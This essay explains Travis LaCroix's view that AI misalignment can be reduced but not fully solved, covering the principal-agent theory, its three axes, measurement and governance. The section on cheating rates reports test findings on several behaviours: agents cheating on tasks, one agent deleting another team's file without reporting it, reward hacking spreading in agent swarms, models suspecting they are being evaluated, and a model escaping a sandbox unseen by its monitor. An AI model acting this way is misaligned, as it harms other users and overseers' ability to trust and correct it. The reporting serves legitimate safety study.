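# Travis LaCroix on why AI misalignment can be reduced but not fully solved

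## What does LaCroix mean by the value alignment problem?

The value alignment problem is the problem of getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to act in line with what people want or value. Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, argues that nobody will solve it once and for all. In his view, a system can only be aligned with particular people, and only to a degree. He therefore thinks the realistic task is to keep misalignment within bounds, which is work for institutions as well as engineers. His argument rests on an unusual definition of the problem, which he adapted from economics.

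### The standard definition and its two halves

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), the latest statement of his view, LaCroix starts from the usual description of the problem, that AI systems should act in accordance with human intentions or values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares several versions of this description. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 of the purpose "which we really desire", the Asilomar AI Principles refer to human values, and later machine learning researchers refer to the user's intentions. People can intend things they do not value and desire things that are bad for them, so a system that met one of these standards could fail another.

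Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, also divided the problem in two. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in an artificial agent so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is which values, if any, to encode. He thought the parts were connected, and he argued against what he called the "simple thesis", that engineers could solve the technical part now and load in whatever values people choose later. Much of AI relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. That resembles utilitarianism, which tells people to maximize happiness, and Gabriel suspected that such systems would be easier to align with theories of that kind than with rights, which rule out some acts however good the overall result. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the literature, found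 that this two-part vocabulary was in common use but that there was much less work on the normative half, and warned that the division obscures how the halves interact.

LaCroix objects that dividing the problem into which values to encode and how to encode them does not explain when or why a system is likely to go wrong. He also thinks the division rests on the false assumption that alignment will follow once people have found the correct values and specified them correctly. A system with a perfect objective can still fail if nobody can check what it does, or if the objective belongs to one group and pursuing it harms another.

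As a criticism of Gabriel this seems to me only half fair.

Gabriel's list of technical difficulties includes evaluating agents whose abilities exceed our own, which is a problem of checking. He also says that the main task for theorists is to find fair principles for people who disagree, rather than true ones. The complaint is a stronger objection to the slogan (which values, and how to encode them) than to Gabriel's paper.

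### A car owner and a mechanic

LaCroix uses the principal-agent problem from economics to describe when misalignment arises. One party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who may not carry it out as the principal would wish. In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), an unpublished draft, he gives five everyday examples. In one, a driver takes her badly running car to a mechanic, who tells her that several parts need replacing. She wants all the necessary work and nothing more, while he may want a bigger bill. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) surveys markets like this, in which the seller both diagnoses and supplies what the customer needs, and can profit from the customer's ignorance.

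Economists put at least as much weight on what the owner does not know or cannot prove as on the conflict of interest. The textbook by Laffont and Martimort, LaCroix's main economic source, covers three information problems, all of which can occur in the same garage.

Hidden information, or adverse selection, exists before the two make a deal. The mechanic knows how skilled he is and the owner does not, so she may pick a bad one. Hidden action, or moral hazard, arises after the deal. The teaching notes *Moral Hazard* (1999) distinguish the two by timing. In moral hazard, the parties have the same information when they agree to a contract, and one of them later does something the other cannot observe. Here, the mechanic takes the car into the back, and the owner cannot tell whether he fitted a new fuel pump or cleaned the old one.

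Non-verifiability can be a problem even when the owner knows everything she needs to know. Suppose she watched him put the old pump back, and he bills her for a new one anyway. If no court or other third party can establish what happened, or if finding out would cost more than the pump, her knowledge is of little use to her.

Without these gaps, Laffont and Martimort show, the principal could offer a contract that "perfectly controls the agent", even if the agent's interests conflict with hers. The mechanic's greed would no longer matter, because the owner would agree to pay only for necessary work, see whether he had done it, and be able to prove it if he had not. But two parties who want exactly the same thing can still fail for lack of information. In LaCroix's toy example, the principal picks a number and the agent has to guess it. Their interests match perfectly because both win the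 same prize if the guess is right, but the agent will usually guess wrong.

Interests may match or conflict, and information may be complete or incomplete, which gives four combinations. Only the two with incomplete information can produce a principal-agent problem. LaCroix concludes that, in the economic model, conflicting values are neither necessary nor sufficient for such a problem. He adds that this can be proved only within the model, which is an idealization. For example, no real car owner knows everything about the repair and can prove it in court for free.

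### The structural definition

LaCroix then replaces the mechanic with an AI system. He defines the value alignment problem structurally, as a problem that arises from how a human principal and an AI agent interact when the principal delegates tasks to the agent. It can arise whenever the agent's objective function is misaligned with the true objective of the principal or principals, or whenever information asymmetries exist between principal and agent.

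An alignment problem in LaCroix's sense exists only when someone delegates a task to a system. The system can be however simple, which is why LaCroix counts racially biased software as a case of misalignment and does not limit the problem to superintelligence. Nyrup (2026), in *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of LaCroix's book, notes that the definition does not directly state what misalignment is. It identifies a class of problems by the shared conditions under which they "can arise".

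An objective function is the quantity that training pushes up or down. LaCroix's example is a program that labels pictures. People want it to correctly label pictures it has not seen before, but the programmers write down something like p(ŷ = y | x, θ), the probability that the predicted label ŷ equals the true label y, given the picture x and the model θ. This is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Training adds a further gap because it uses one set of pictures in the hope that success will carry over to others. The proxy is a good one for picture labels, but a faithful proxy is far harder to find for a goal such as reducing crime.

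Either condition is enough, because the two are joined by "or". The plural "principals" allows for people who want different things from the same system. LaCroix derives three axes from these parts, along which misalignment can vary.

The objectives axis measures how closely the objective a system is given or trained on matches what the principal wants. Gabriel describes an agent that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners by maximizing its score. It went in circles, scored very well and never finished the race.

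The information axis is how far the principal can observe, understand and verify what the system does. For example, a bank might buy a neural network to assess loan applications. Even if the network's objective is exactly right, the staff may have no way to find out why it rejected a particular applicant.

The principals axis measures how many people's interests are at stake and how much those interests conflict. Nyrup considers privacy on online platforms a clear case, because users and owners delegate tasks to the same system and it serves their aims very unequally. LaCroix uses "shareholders" for the people who build, deploy, regulate or use a system, whether or not they own stock, and "stakeholders" for the people it affects. The groups can overlap.

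Nyrup fully accepts the objectives axis but has doubts about how LaCroix handles the other two. In the economic cases, the agent usually knows more about his own conduct than the principal does; the mechanic, for example, knows what he did with the pump. But an AI system may have no usable information about its own behavior. LaCroix can reply that his information axis only requires the principal to lack knowledge, and Nyrup's objection leaves that requirement intact. The economic remedies apply less well to AI, since a contract designed to make the agent reveal what he knows is no use if he does not know it.

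Discussing the principals axis, Nyrup imagines a child killed in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips. She never used the technology or delegated anything to it, and her exclusion is a large part of the injustice. LaCroix does allow people affected by a system to count as principals. That is a reasonable moral position, but it uses the word "principal" much more broadly than economists do, and the economic theory LaCroix borrows does not support it.

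LaCroix also links his axes to terms from technical AI safety research. He matches the objectives axis to outer alignment, which concerns whether the stated objective is the right one, and the information axis to inner alignment, which concerns whether a system trained on a good objective behaves accordingly. The link between inner alignment and information is loose, because a system can depart from a good objective whether or not anyone is able to notice.

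### What "orthogonal" means here

LaCroix calls the three axes orthogonal, by which he means "analytical separability, not empirical independence". Reducing misalignment on one axis does not guarantee less of it on another, and problems can start on any of them. This is a weaker claim than the geometric term would suggest, since in geometry a move along one orthogonal axis leaves the others unchanged.

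Predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur, shows how the axes overlap in practice. Developers cannot train a model on future crime, so they use past arrests as a proxy. Arrests depend heavily on where the police were patrolling, and officers who follow the forecasts return to the same neighborhoods and make more arrests there. The problem begins as a fault in the objective, but it also hides information, because the arrest records look like a measure of crime. The residents who suffer most from the error are also the least able to correct it.

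Improvement on one axis can make another worse. A more accurate objective may need more data and more complicated training, which makes the system harder to understand. Consulting more of the people affected can make it harder to write down a single objective. "Distinct" would have been a safer word than "orthogonal", but separating the axes is still useful because someone who has fixed the objective still has to ask who can check the system and whom it serves.

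### From language to governance

LaCroix wrote his doctorate on complex signals, then worked on AI ethics at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, before teaching at Dalhousie University and, from 2024, at Durham. He first gave a talk on language and alignment in November 2021, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, and the draft followed in July 2022. In it, he argued that if alignment is mainly about conveying information, harder tasks need a richer means of communication, and that natural language is uniquely rich because speakers can combine a limited stock of words into unlimited new meanings. He concluded that language is necessary but not sufficient for "robust" alignment, meaning alignment close enough to perfect for the stakes involved.

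LaCroix revised the paper for the journal *Philosophical Studies* as *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2024). He kept the main claim but added a fallback claim that language is at least highly valuable for aligning values. He also denied that large language models were grounds for optimism, since in his view they learn the form of language without its meaning. Yet he allowed that a merely functional grasp of language might be enough to deal with some forms of misalignment. This is a large concession, because a system that reliably acts on plain-language instructions could meet the requirement whatever philosophers decide about meaning.

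Broadview Press published the textbook, *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2025), the next spring. LaCroix told Durham University that it grew out of a course on computing and society at Dalhousie, for which he could find only material that was too advanced or scattered across journal articles. He also wanted to move the discussion away from speculative future systems. He said the problem is urgent because a small number of very powerful actors develop and deploy today's AI. The book has a chapter on each axis and a later chapter on the language argument, in a part called "Mitigating Misalignment".

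LaCroix's 2026 paper, written for FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, does not use the language argument. It treats alignment as a governance problem and gives misaligned objectives a larger role than the draft did. In 2022 LaCroix called asymmetric information "the real cause" of alignment problems. In 2026 he says that misaligned objectives can produce them in AI, although they cannot do so alone in the economic model. A human agent has his own values, but a machine has only the objective that people program into it, and LaCroix thinks it is impossible to specify that objective completely and correctly.

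A defender of the 2022 position could answer that failing to specify what one wants is a failure to pass on information. The draft comes close to this argument. But the later version is easier to defend because it depends on whether people really are unable to write down what they want. It does not require applying a theorem about contracts between people to machines, which do not sign contracts.

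## Why does he think delegation leaves some misalignment in place?

The 2026 version of LaCroix's view rests partly on the claim that people cannot write down exactly what they want, which covers only the objectives axis. He also argues that people cannot fully check what AI systems do, and that the people a system affects want incompatible things. The three arguments differ a good deal in strength.

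### A forecast that keeps coming true

LaCroix argues that developers use proxies at every stage of building a system. The task they choose stands in for a real-world problem, the training data for the world, and the benchmark for the conditions in which people will use the model. The model has no access to the goals behind these proxies, so an error remains unless a person catches it.

His main example is the feedback loop in predictive policing, which he describes without numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that two districts, Northside and Southside, have equal amounts of crime. The police used to patrol Northside more heavily, so 60% of last year's arrests happened there. The city assigns its 100 officers in proportion to those arrests, sending 60 to Northside and 40 to Southside. Because crime is equal, an officer makes the same number of arrests in either district, say 20 a year. That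 produces 1,200 arrests in Northside and 800 in Southside, which is the same 60/40 split as the year before.

The same thing will happen next year. If the city had started from a 90/10 split, the new arrests would have confirmed that split just as well. The error is also hard to notice because the predicted arrests match the actual ones.

With proportional patrols, the error stays the same size, but it grows if the city favors the higher-ranked district more strongly. If the city assigns officers in proportion to the square of last year's arrests, Northside's share rises from 60% to about 69%, then 84%, then 96%. Even the proportional rule goes wrong when crime rates really differ. If Southside had 10% more crime, each officer there would make 10% more arrests, and patrols would shift toward Southside, past the correct split (about 52/48), until almost every officer worked there.

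The city could easily break the loop in this example by dividing arrests by the number of officers, which gives 20 in both districts and shows that crime is equal. It could also survey victims. The case therefore shows that a bad proxy can last indefinitely, but not that every proxy must be bad. A further gap would remain even with a perfect map of where crime happens. LaCroix charitably assumes that the police want to reduce crime, and officers would still not know from the map how to do that.

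LaCroix claims in general that nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. He is more careful when he discusses policing, where he asks only for proxies that are "sufficiently faithful" and says that these are often difficult or impossible to find for complex social tasks. The more careful claim is better because some objectives can be specified exactly. The rules of chess define winning, so a program's objective can be precisely what its owner wants if she wants to win, but they don't define what would make the game enjoyable for her daughter, if that is what she wants.

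Developers could instead let the system work out the objective. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches how people behave and infers what reward they are pursuing. LaCroix replies that many rewards fit the same behavior. A woman who walks to work may want exercise, or to save money, or to avoid the bus. The method also assumes that people act optimally, which they don't. Where the stakes are high, there may not be time to watch enough of their behavior. These are good reasons to regard a learned objective as another proxy, but they don't establish how closely it can match what people want, especially since, as LaCroix points out, one can also ask people what they prefer.

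### What the economics supports

In 2022 LaCroix summarized the information argument in a table of the cases in which a principal-agent problem can arise:

| | Values aligned | Values misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Perfect information** | No | No |
| **Imperfect information** | Yes | Yes |

The surprising "no" at the top right relies on the contract result from economics. Suppose a necessary repair costs the mechanic $100 in parts and time, and he could make another $150 by replacing parts that still work. An owner who can see everything offers him $110 for the necessary repair and nothing if he does any more. The mechanic is as greedy as before, but he would now lose money by padding the job.

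Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, also assume that the owner makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and that a court will enforce the contract and punish a breach. LaCroix partly agrees, and credits Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, with the point that a contract needs adequate incentives or penalties as well as information. A court cannot usefully fine a program, but an owner who knew everything about a program could rewrite it, which she cannot do to the mechanic.

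The "yes" in the bottom-left cell relies on the number-guessing game, which LaCroix uses as evidence that a principal-agent problem does not require conflicting values. Laffont and Martimort, his own economic source, classify such cases differently. They assign groups with identical objectives and scattered information to an older field, the theory of teams, and regard incentive questions as outside its scope. For them, conflicting objectives and decentralized information are "the two basic ingredients of incentive theory". On that classification, only the bottom-right cell holds a principal-agent problem, so such a problem does require conflict.

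What economists call the problem matters less than how to fix it. A task can fail in the bottom-left cell, and LaCroix is right that shared goals do not guarantee success. But the principal in the guessing game can solve the problem by saying "seven", so the game does not explain why any failure would remain once people are free to talk.

The explanation depends on agency costs, which Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined in *Theory of the Firm* for company owners and the managers they hire. These costs are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on "bonding" (guaranteeing that he will behave, or that he will pay if he doesn't), and the residual loss, which is the harm the principal still suffers because the agent's decisions differ from the best ones for her.

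Suppose a taxi firm loses $10,000 a year to a garage that overcharges. Inspections costing $2,000 would cut the overcharging to $3,000, and a guarantee that costs the garage $500 would cut it further to $2,000. The agency costs would then total $4,500. Inspections thorough enough to end the overcharging would cost $7,000, so it makes sense to stop earlier and accept the remaining $2,000 in overcharging.

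LaCroix cites Jensen and Meckling only in a footnote, but their work is the closest economic precedent for his view that people can reduce misalignment but not eliminate it. They held that it is "generally impossible" to ensure at zero cost that the agent makes optimal decisions, and that a firm that tolerates some divergence can be perfectly efficient.

This doesn't fully support LaCroix's strongest claims. The taxi firm's loss remains because removing it costs too much, and cheaper inspections would reduce it. Jensen and Meckling also expected some divergence in "most" agency relationships, which allows for exceptions.

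### Is AI harder to check than a mechanic?

LaCroix thinks the information gaps are worse with AI, and he finds a counterpart for each of the three that economists describe. Adverse selection corresponds to adopting a neural network whose workings nobody can interpret because they are spread over millions or billions of parameters. Moral hazard corresponds to a model that did well in training and then acts unpredictably on unfamiliar data. Non-verifiability corresponds to the difficulty of overseeing systems as they become more complex and widespread. He adds that some may become so opaque that no feasible method of verification exists, particularly where a question has no single correct answer.

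An opaque system can still produce answers that are easy to check. If a program finds the factors of a large number, anyone can check them by multiplying, without knowing how the program works. The argument is strongest when the output is as hard to judge as the system's inner workings, as with advice on a custody dispute.

Nyrup objects that an AI system may have no usable information about itself. The mechanic's overcharging persists partly because he knows something the owner doesn't and profits from keeping it to himself. If a system has no such private knowledge, people's ignorance about it is more like ignorance about a disease. Research can reduce that ignorance, and nobody gains by obstructing the research, except perhaps the company that sells the system. People may still know very little about the system, but the economic explanation of why their ignorance lasts no longer applies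 to the system itself.

LaCroix now gives information a smaller role in his account than he did in 2022, when his view implied that perfect information would eliminate misalignment. The 2024 version of the paper mixes his earlier and later positions. It gives the structural definition, on which either a misaligned objective or an information gap can produce the problem, but a page later it describes information gaps as "necessary and sufficient" for such problems. If they are necessary, a misaligned objective can never produce one by itself. "Sufficient" is also too strong, since taxi passengers usually get home even when they know less about the streets than their drivers.

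By 2026 LaCroix had in effect changed the top-right cell of his table to "yes", at least for AI. The police example suggests he was right. A city could know everything about its forecasting software, including that the forecasts merely reflect where police patrol, and still have no good measure of crime to use instead.

### The shrinking set of shared values

LaCroix's argument on the principals axis starts from the fact that adding people to a group can shrink the set of values they all share but never enlarge it. He thinks the set shrinks so quickly that, for specific preferences, the set shared by all humans is "effectively empty". Abstract values such as justice and welfare may still be shared, but he considers them too coarse to train a system on.

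A calculation that LaCroix does not use illustrates how quickly full agreement becomes less likely as a group grows. Suppose each of n people answers yes to a yes/no question with probability 1/2, independently of the others. They all say yes with probability (1/2)^n and all say no with the same probability, so they all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)^n = 1/2^(n−1). Out of 1,000 such questions, two people would agree on about 500, five people on about 62, ten people on about two, and twenty people probably on none.

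The independence assumption is unrealistic because people get their values from the same parents, schools and religions. If a million people belonged to five groups whose members always answered alike, there would be only five independent answers, and the chance of full agreement would be 1/16. Assuming that every question splits people evenly also exaggerates the disagreement, because some questions are close to settled. But even near-consensus rarely produces unanimity in a large crowd. If 99% of people would say yes to something, the chance that everyone says yes is about 90% for ten people chosen at random, 37% for a hundred, and less than 1 in 20,000 for a thousand.

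LaCroix is right that a large population will have few specific values in common, but it is less clear that this matters for every system. If one user wants a writing assistant to be formal and another wants it to be chatty, the same assistant can oblige both. Such differences become a conflict when a single decision has to hold for everybody. If Northside and Southside each want 60 of the city's 100 officers, no software can satisfy both, however well its designers understand it. Because better engineering cannot remove this kind of conflict, it is LaCroix's most secure reason for expecting some misalignment to remain.

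The number of such conflicts depends on who counts as a principal. LaCroix includes everyone a system affects, and his book extends the principals axis to environmental damage and to artists whose work companies use without permission. Nyrup does not regard harms to outsiders, like the child in the mine, as problems of delegation. Nyrup suggests using the name "value alignment problem" only for the objectives axis and treating it as one part of a broader class of problems that arise when people delegate to AI.

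Nyrup says this may be a "terminological quibble", but adopting his usage would change which systems count as aligned. A company could truthfully call its system aligned even if the minerals in its chips came from a mine that kills children. Nyrup would still call that a grave injustice, but not misalignment. On LaCroix's usage, the same system is misaligned, and complete alignment is much harder to reach because so many people must be satisfied, which partly explains his pessimism.

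LaCroix could answer that a narrow definition makes it too easy for companies to declare success, but it is unclear whether he would. His list of publications from April 2026 has no reply to the review of his book in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* (Humphreys (2026), *Book Review*), and it predates Nyrup's review, which appeared in June.

### Why scale should make things worse

LaCroix combines the three arguments in what he calls the scaling hypothesis for value-aligned AI. In machine learning, the scaling hypothesis is that performance improves with larger models, more data and more computing power. LaCroix's version is that alignment gets harder as systems become more general and more widely deployed, and as the people they affect become more diverse.

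A more general system has to behave well in more situations, many of them unlike those it was trained on. Wider deployment exposes it to laws and customs that its developers did not anticipate, and a more diverse public is more likely to hold incompatible values. LaCroix adds that the expertise and computing resources needed to understand the largest models are concentrated in a few institutions, so the people affected become less able to contest those institutions' decisions.

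As a contrasting case, LaCroix gives AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein, a problem many biologists had considered intractable. He attributes part of its success to its narrowness, since the objective is easy to formalize and few people have a direct stake in it. He could have added that biologists can compare its predictions with structures measured in the laboratory. AlphaFold is a large neural network and hardly transparent, so its success suggests that being able to check a system's answers can make up for not understanding how it reached them.

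LaCroix describes the hypothesis as a "structural claim" about how the axes interact, not a formal theorem. It is plausible as a claim about difficulty. Later he goes further and writes that misalignment itself "scales with model size, data scope, and computational power". That does not follow from the greater difficulty. Long bridges are harder to build than short ones, but they do not fall down more often, because engineers take more care with them. A larger model could likewise be harder to inspect and still do what people ask more reliably. LaCroix offers no measurements that would settle the question, and he doubts that anyone can measure misalignment when the objective is sufficiently complex.

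### Does every delegation leave something over?

LaCroix's definition does not commit him to the view that any delegation to an AI system leaves some misalignment, since a problem that "can arise" need not arise. For example, someone who has a program add up a column of figures has delegated a task, but the objective is exact, she can check the total by hand, and the result need not matter to anyone else.

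LaCroix seems inconsistent about whether alignment is always partial. He writes that it is "always relative and always partial", which sounds like a claim about every system. But two sentences later he calls alignment *simpliciter*, or complete alignment on every axis and for every relevant principal, incoherent "for sufficiently complex systems". When he discusses AlphaFold, he also allows that systems with narrow targets and easily formalized objectives lend themselves to alignment *simpliciter*, which would mean that alignment is not always partial.

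LaCroix's arguments can support the claim restricted to "sufficiently complex" systems, but he does not specify how complex a system must be. If the phrase only meant "too complex to align completely", the claim would be true by definition. The scaling hypothesis gives it some content by tying complexity to generality, deployment and the diversity of the people affected. By that standard, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users clearly qualifies. Software that looks for tumors in hospital scans is harder to classify. Its task is as narrow as AlphaFold's, but patients, doctors and insurers may disagree about how many false alarms to accept for each tumor found early.

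## If alignment comes in degrees, how much is enough and who decides?

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two versions of the tumor software. Out of every 100 tumors, Version A misses two and Version B misses five, but A raises 300 false alarms a month and B only 100. A patient who fears cancer above all would choose A, while the insurer who pays for the follow-up scans might well choose B.

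In 2022 LaCroix wrote that alignment is a matter of degree, running "from perfectly misaligned to perfectly aligned". He called alignment "robust" when it is close enough for the stakes, and he deliberately left that threshold vague because it depends on the context. By 2026 he had added that the degree is always relative to some principal. On this view, Version A is closely aligned with the patient and less closely aligned with the insurer, and it has no degree of alignment apart from such relations.

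Someone still has to decide how much alignment is enough for a particular system. The obvious first step would be to measure how aligned it is.

### Can anyone measure the gap?

LaCroix thinks that measuring degrees of misalignment is "impossible in principle" when the objective is complex enough. To measure the gap between a system's objective and what people want, a tester would need a precise statement of what people want, and developers only use proxies because they lack one. If a reliable measure of the gap did exist, developers could use it to build a better proxy, which he thinks they can't do for complex goals.

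But people can often rank outcomes that they could not have specified in advance. A woman who asks two programs to write a eulogy for her father may be unable to define a good eulogy, yet know which draft she would rather read out. Her choice shows which program came closer to what she wanted, though not by how much. Developers already use choices like hers to train language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. LaCroix is right that a measure of the gap would help developers build a better proxy, but they routinely use people's choices this way, so this is no reason to think the measure cannot exist.

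A better proxy also doesn't have to be perfect. In the policing example, the city would learn from a survey of victims that its arrest records exaggerate crime in Northside. It could then assign officers according to the survey, though the survey would also be flawed because some victims would not answer. The city would have found and closed part of the gap without knowing how much remained.

The misalignment that remains is likely to be the hardest to see. Once developers have trained a program on people's choices, many of its remaining faults will be ones those people overlook, such as a touching but invented story about the father. Asking the same people again won't reveal them. LaCroix also points out, following work by Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli, that benchmarks steer research. Once one kind of model does well on a popular benchmark, researchers keep refining that kind, and the benchmark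 comes to look like the natural standard. These are good reasons to distrust any single measure, especially one in long use. They support his milder remark that a full statement of the true objective is "rarely possible", but not the claim that measurement is impossible in principle.

"More aligned" and "less aligned" can be meaningful without a number. Suppose a Version C of the hospital's software misses five tumors in 100 and raises 300 false alarms. Patient and insurer can agree that A is better than C, because A misses fewer tumors and raises no more false alarms. But A and B can't be ranked until someone says whose preferences count, and even a single patient has to decide how many false alarms she would accept to catch one more tumor. A ranking that leaves some pairs unordered fits LaCroix's view that alignment is relative, and fits it better than a single scale would.

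### What a cheating rate measures

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Deleting the file freed up space but harmed the other team, so even this test depends partly on whose interests the testers count.

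Gray Swan could get these figures without a complete definition of good behavior because it only had to recognize some kinds of bad behavior. Even judging whether an agent cheated can be unreliable, however. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) deals with this by planting detectable shortcuts in programming tasks, so software can record whether an agent took one. A behavior this narrow can clearly be measured.

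Getting from such a rate to a degree of alignment is much harder. A model with a 4% rate might cheat in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24, or it might cheat in one of every 25 runs of each scenario. A company whose work resembles the one bad scenario would want to know which pattern the model follows. Agents may also behave differently around other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that agents which rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the teammate's cheat had passed as acceptable work, 94% of them cheated.

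Models may also notice that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This leaves little evidence of whether the model would behave worse outside tests. Out of 1,000 trials of such a model, only about 40 would show what it does without that suspicion, which is too few to tell a cheating rate of 1% from one of 3%. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that Anthropic's own audit linked test awareness to a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. The company gave almost no estimate of whether the awareness made the model's behavior better or worse.

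AISI also measured something closer to the information axis. It told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Excluding refusals makes sense for judging how well the monitor works, but an estimate of how often the model would escape should count them. A developer could therefore make a model that cheats less but is harder to monitor, and neither figure would show whether it was more aligned overall.

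### When an imperfect agent is good enough

A principal does not need an overall score to decide whether to hand over a particular decision. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) work out when she should. They consider the agent's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its alignment (how closely its preferences match hers) and its reach (which options it has). The principal is uncertain about all three, and she delegates if she expects to do better than by deciding herself.

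Delegating every possible decision is rational only under extremely demanding conditions. Suppose Alice is thinking of letting Bob decide everything for her. Theorem 3.4 in the paper shows, under some technical assumptions, that this is rational only if Bob would share every strict preference she would have once she knew exactly what he believes and wants. His preferences can differ from hers only where she would be indifferent. If, knowing all this about Bob, she would prefer X to Y but he would choose Y, then the decisions she delegates would include the choice between X and Y, and she would do better to make that one herself.

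A limited task can tolerate much more disagreement. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, put here in dollars, someone will offer Alice a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She can decide whether to buy it or let Bob decide. She thinks rain is 50% likely. Bob will say either 60% or 40%, and she is sure that he is too cautious, and that it will rain if he says 60% and won't if he says 40%. At a price of 50 cents, she would expect to break even by deciding for herself. Bob would buy only if it was going to rain, which is worth 25 cents to her on average. She wouldn't do better by deciding for herself at any price, yet they can still disagree. At 90 cents, Bob would never buy, while Alice would want the ticket if she had heard him say 60%.

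Bob and Alice have the same values in that example but different values in another, where a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal chance. Alice can open the box and take what is inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own, she should always open it, which gives her an average of 2.00. Bob can rule out one of the two values that the box does not hold. But opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to him than to Alice, with even odds, and he decides based on his own payoff.

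| Value Bob rules out | Average of the other two | Fully aligned Bob | Bob with +4 | Bob with −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | Opens | Opens | Leaves shut |
| 8 | −1 | Leaves shut | Opens | Leaves shut |
| **Alice's average payoff** | | **2.33** | **2.00** | **1.83** |

A fully aligned Bob would earn Alice 14/6, or 2.33, so his extra knowledge is worth having. If the two shifts are equally likely, she gets 23/12, or 1.92, and should open the box herself. If the shifts were only half a point either way, Bob would make the same choices as a fully aligned agent and she would still get 2.33, as she would with any shift between −1.5 and +1.

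These payoffs are calculated from the paper's set-up. Herrmann and colleagues instead use a score on which lower is better. They print Bob's score as −0.917, but their table gives −1.83. Alice's score of −2.00 is lower than either figure, so their verdict against delegating still holds.

The table also shows why distance from the principal's values is a poor guide to harm. Bob's values are further from Alice's with +4 than with −3, yet she does better with +4. A different set of values in the box could reverse that result. How much misalignment she can accept therefore depends on which decisions the agent will face.

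An agent's reach, meaning the options it has, can matter more than its accuracy or alignment. An enemy who must give Alice either $5 or $6 is more useful to her than a friend who can give her only $4. But an agent with more options may also have worse ones. Herrmann and colleagues mention that an AI system might be capable of sophisticated manipulation that people are not.

Their approach casts doubt on LaCroix's 2022 claim that arbitrarily high stakes call for arbitrarily close alignment. If every payoff in the box example and both of Bob's shifts were a million times larger, Alice's decisions about whether to delegate would stay the same, because deciding for herself would also be riskier. People let surgeons operate on them even though surgeons have interests of their own, since the alternative is usually worse. LaCroix could reply that he was only defining "robust". He later asked whether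 a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost, which leaves more room for comparing the alternatives.

High stakes make it harder to find out what Bob is like. If the decision comes up often and mistakes do little harm, Alice can try both deciding for herself and letting Bob decide, and see which works better. Herrmann and colleagues simulated this and found that her choices tended toward the better policy, but they warn that trial and error is less useful as the stakes rise. Alice then has to rely on her prior beliefs about Bob, and for an AI system those beliefs will rest largely on tests like Gray Swan's.

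### Who sets the threshold?

Alice is also the only principal in the example. When a hospital adopts software, the people who decide may not be the people harmed by a mistake.

LaCroix approaches the question through inductive risk, an idea from the philosophy of science. Anyone who accepts a claim on incomplete evidence risks being wrong, so how much evidence is enough depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose Version A will save one life a year if it works and cause nine deaths a year if it has a hidden fault. The hospital should use it only if it is more than 90% sure that it works, because at exactly 90% the expected gain (0.9 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.1 × 9). If a fault would cause only one death a year, the hospital would need to be only more than 50% sure.

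Now suppose the managers count only the deaths they expect families to sue over, say three of the nine. Their threshold falls to 75%. If the tests leave everyone 80% sure that the software works, the managers will switch it on, and patients who count all nine deaths will object. Both groups agree about the evidence, so their disagreement is only over whose losses count.

LaCroix turns to inductive risk because he believes that alignment with complex goals cannot be measured, but he doesn't need that premise. The hospital faces the same judgment whenever it isn't certain, however good its measurements are. This part of his case for governance therefore holds even if his argument about measurement fails.

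He assigns different institutions to each axis. For objectives, he lists internal safety boards, regulators, standards bodies and liability rules, which influence what developers aim for. If the hospital had to pay for all nine deaths, its managers would have reason to adopt the 90% threshold. He places audits, transparency requirements, incident reports and independent evaluators, which would include AISI and Gray Swan, on the information axis. An auditor might find the hidden fault, or make the hospital more confident that there is none. He suggests public consultation, representation for the people affected and democratic oversight for the principals axis. A panel of patients could help decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

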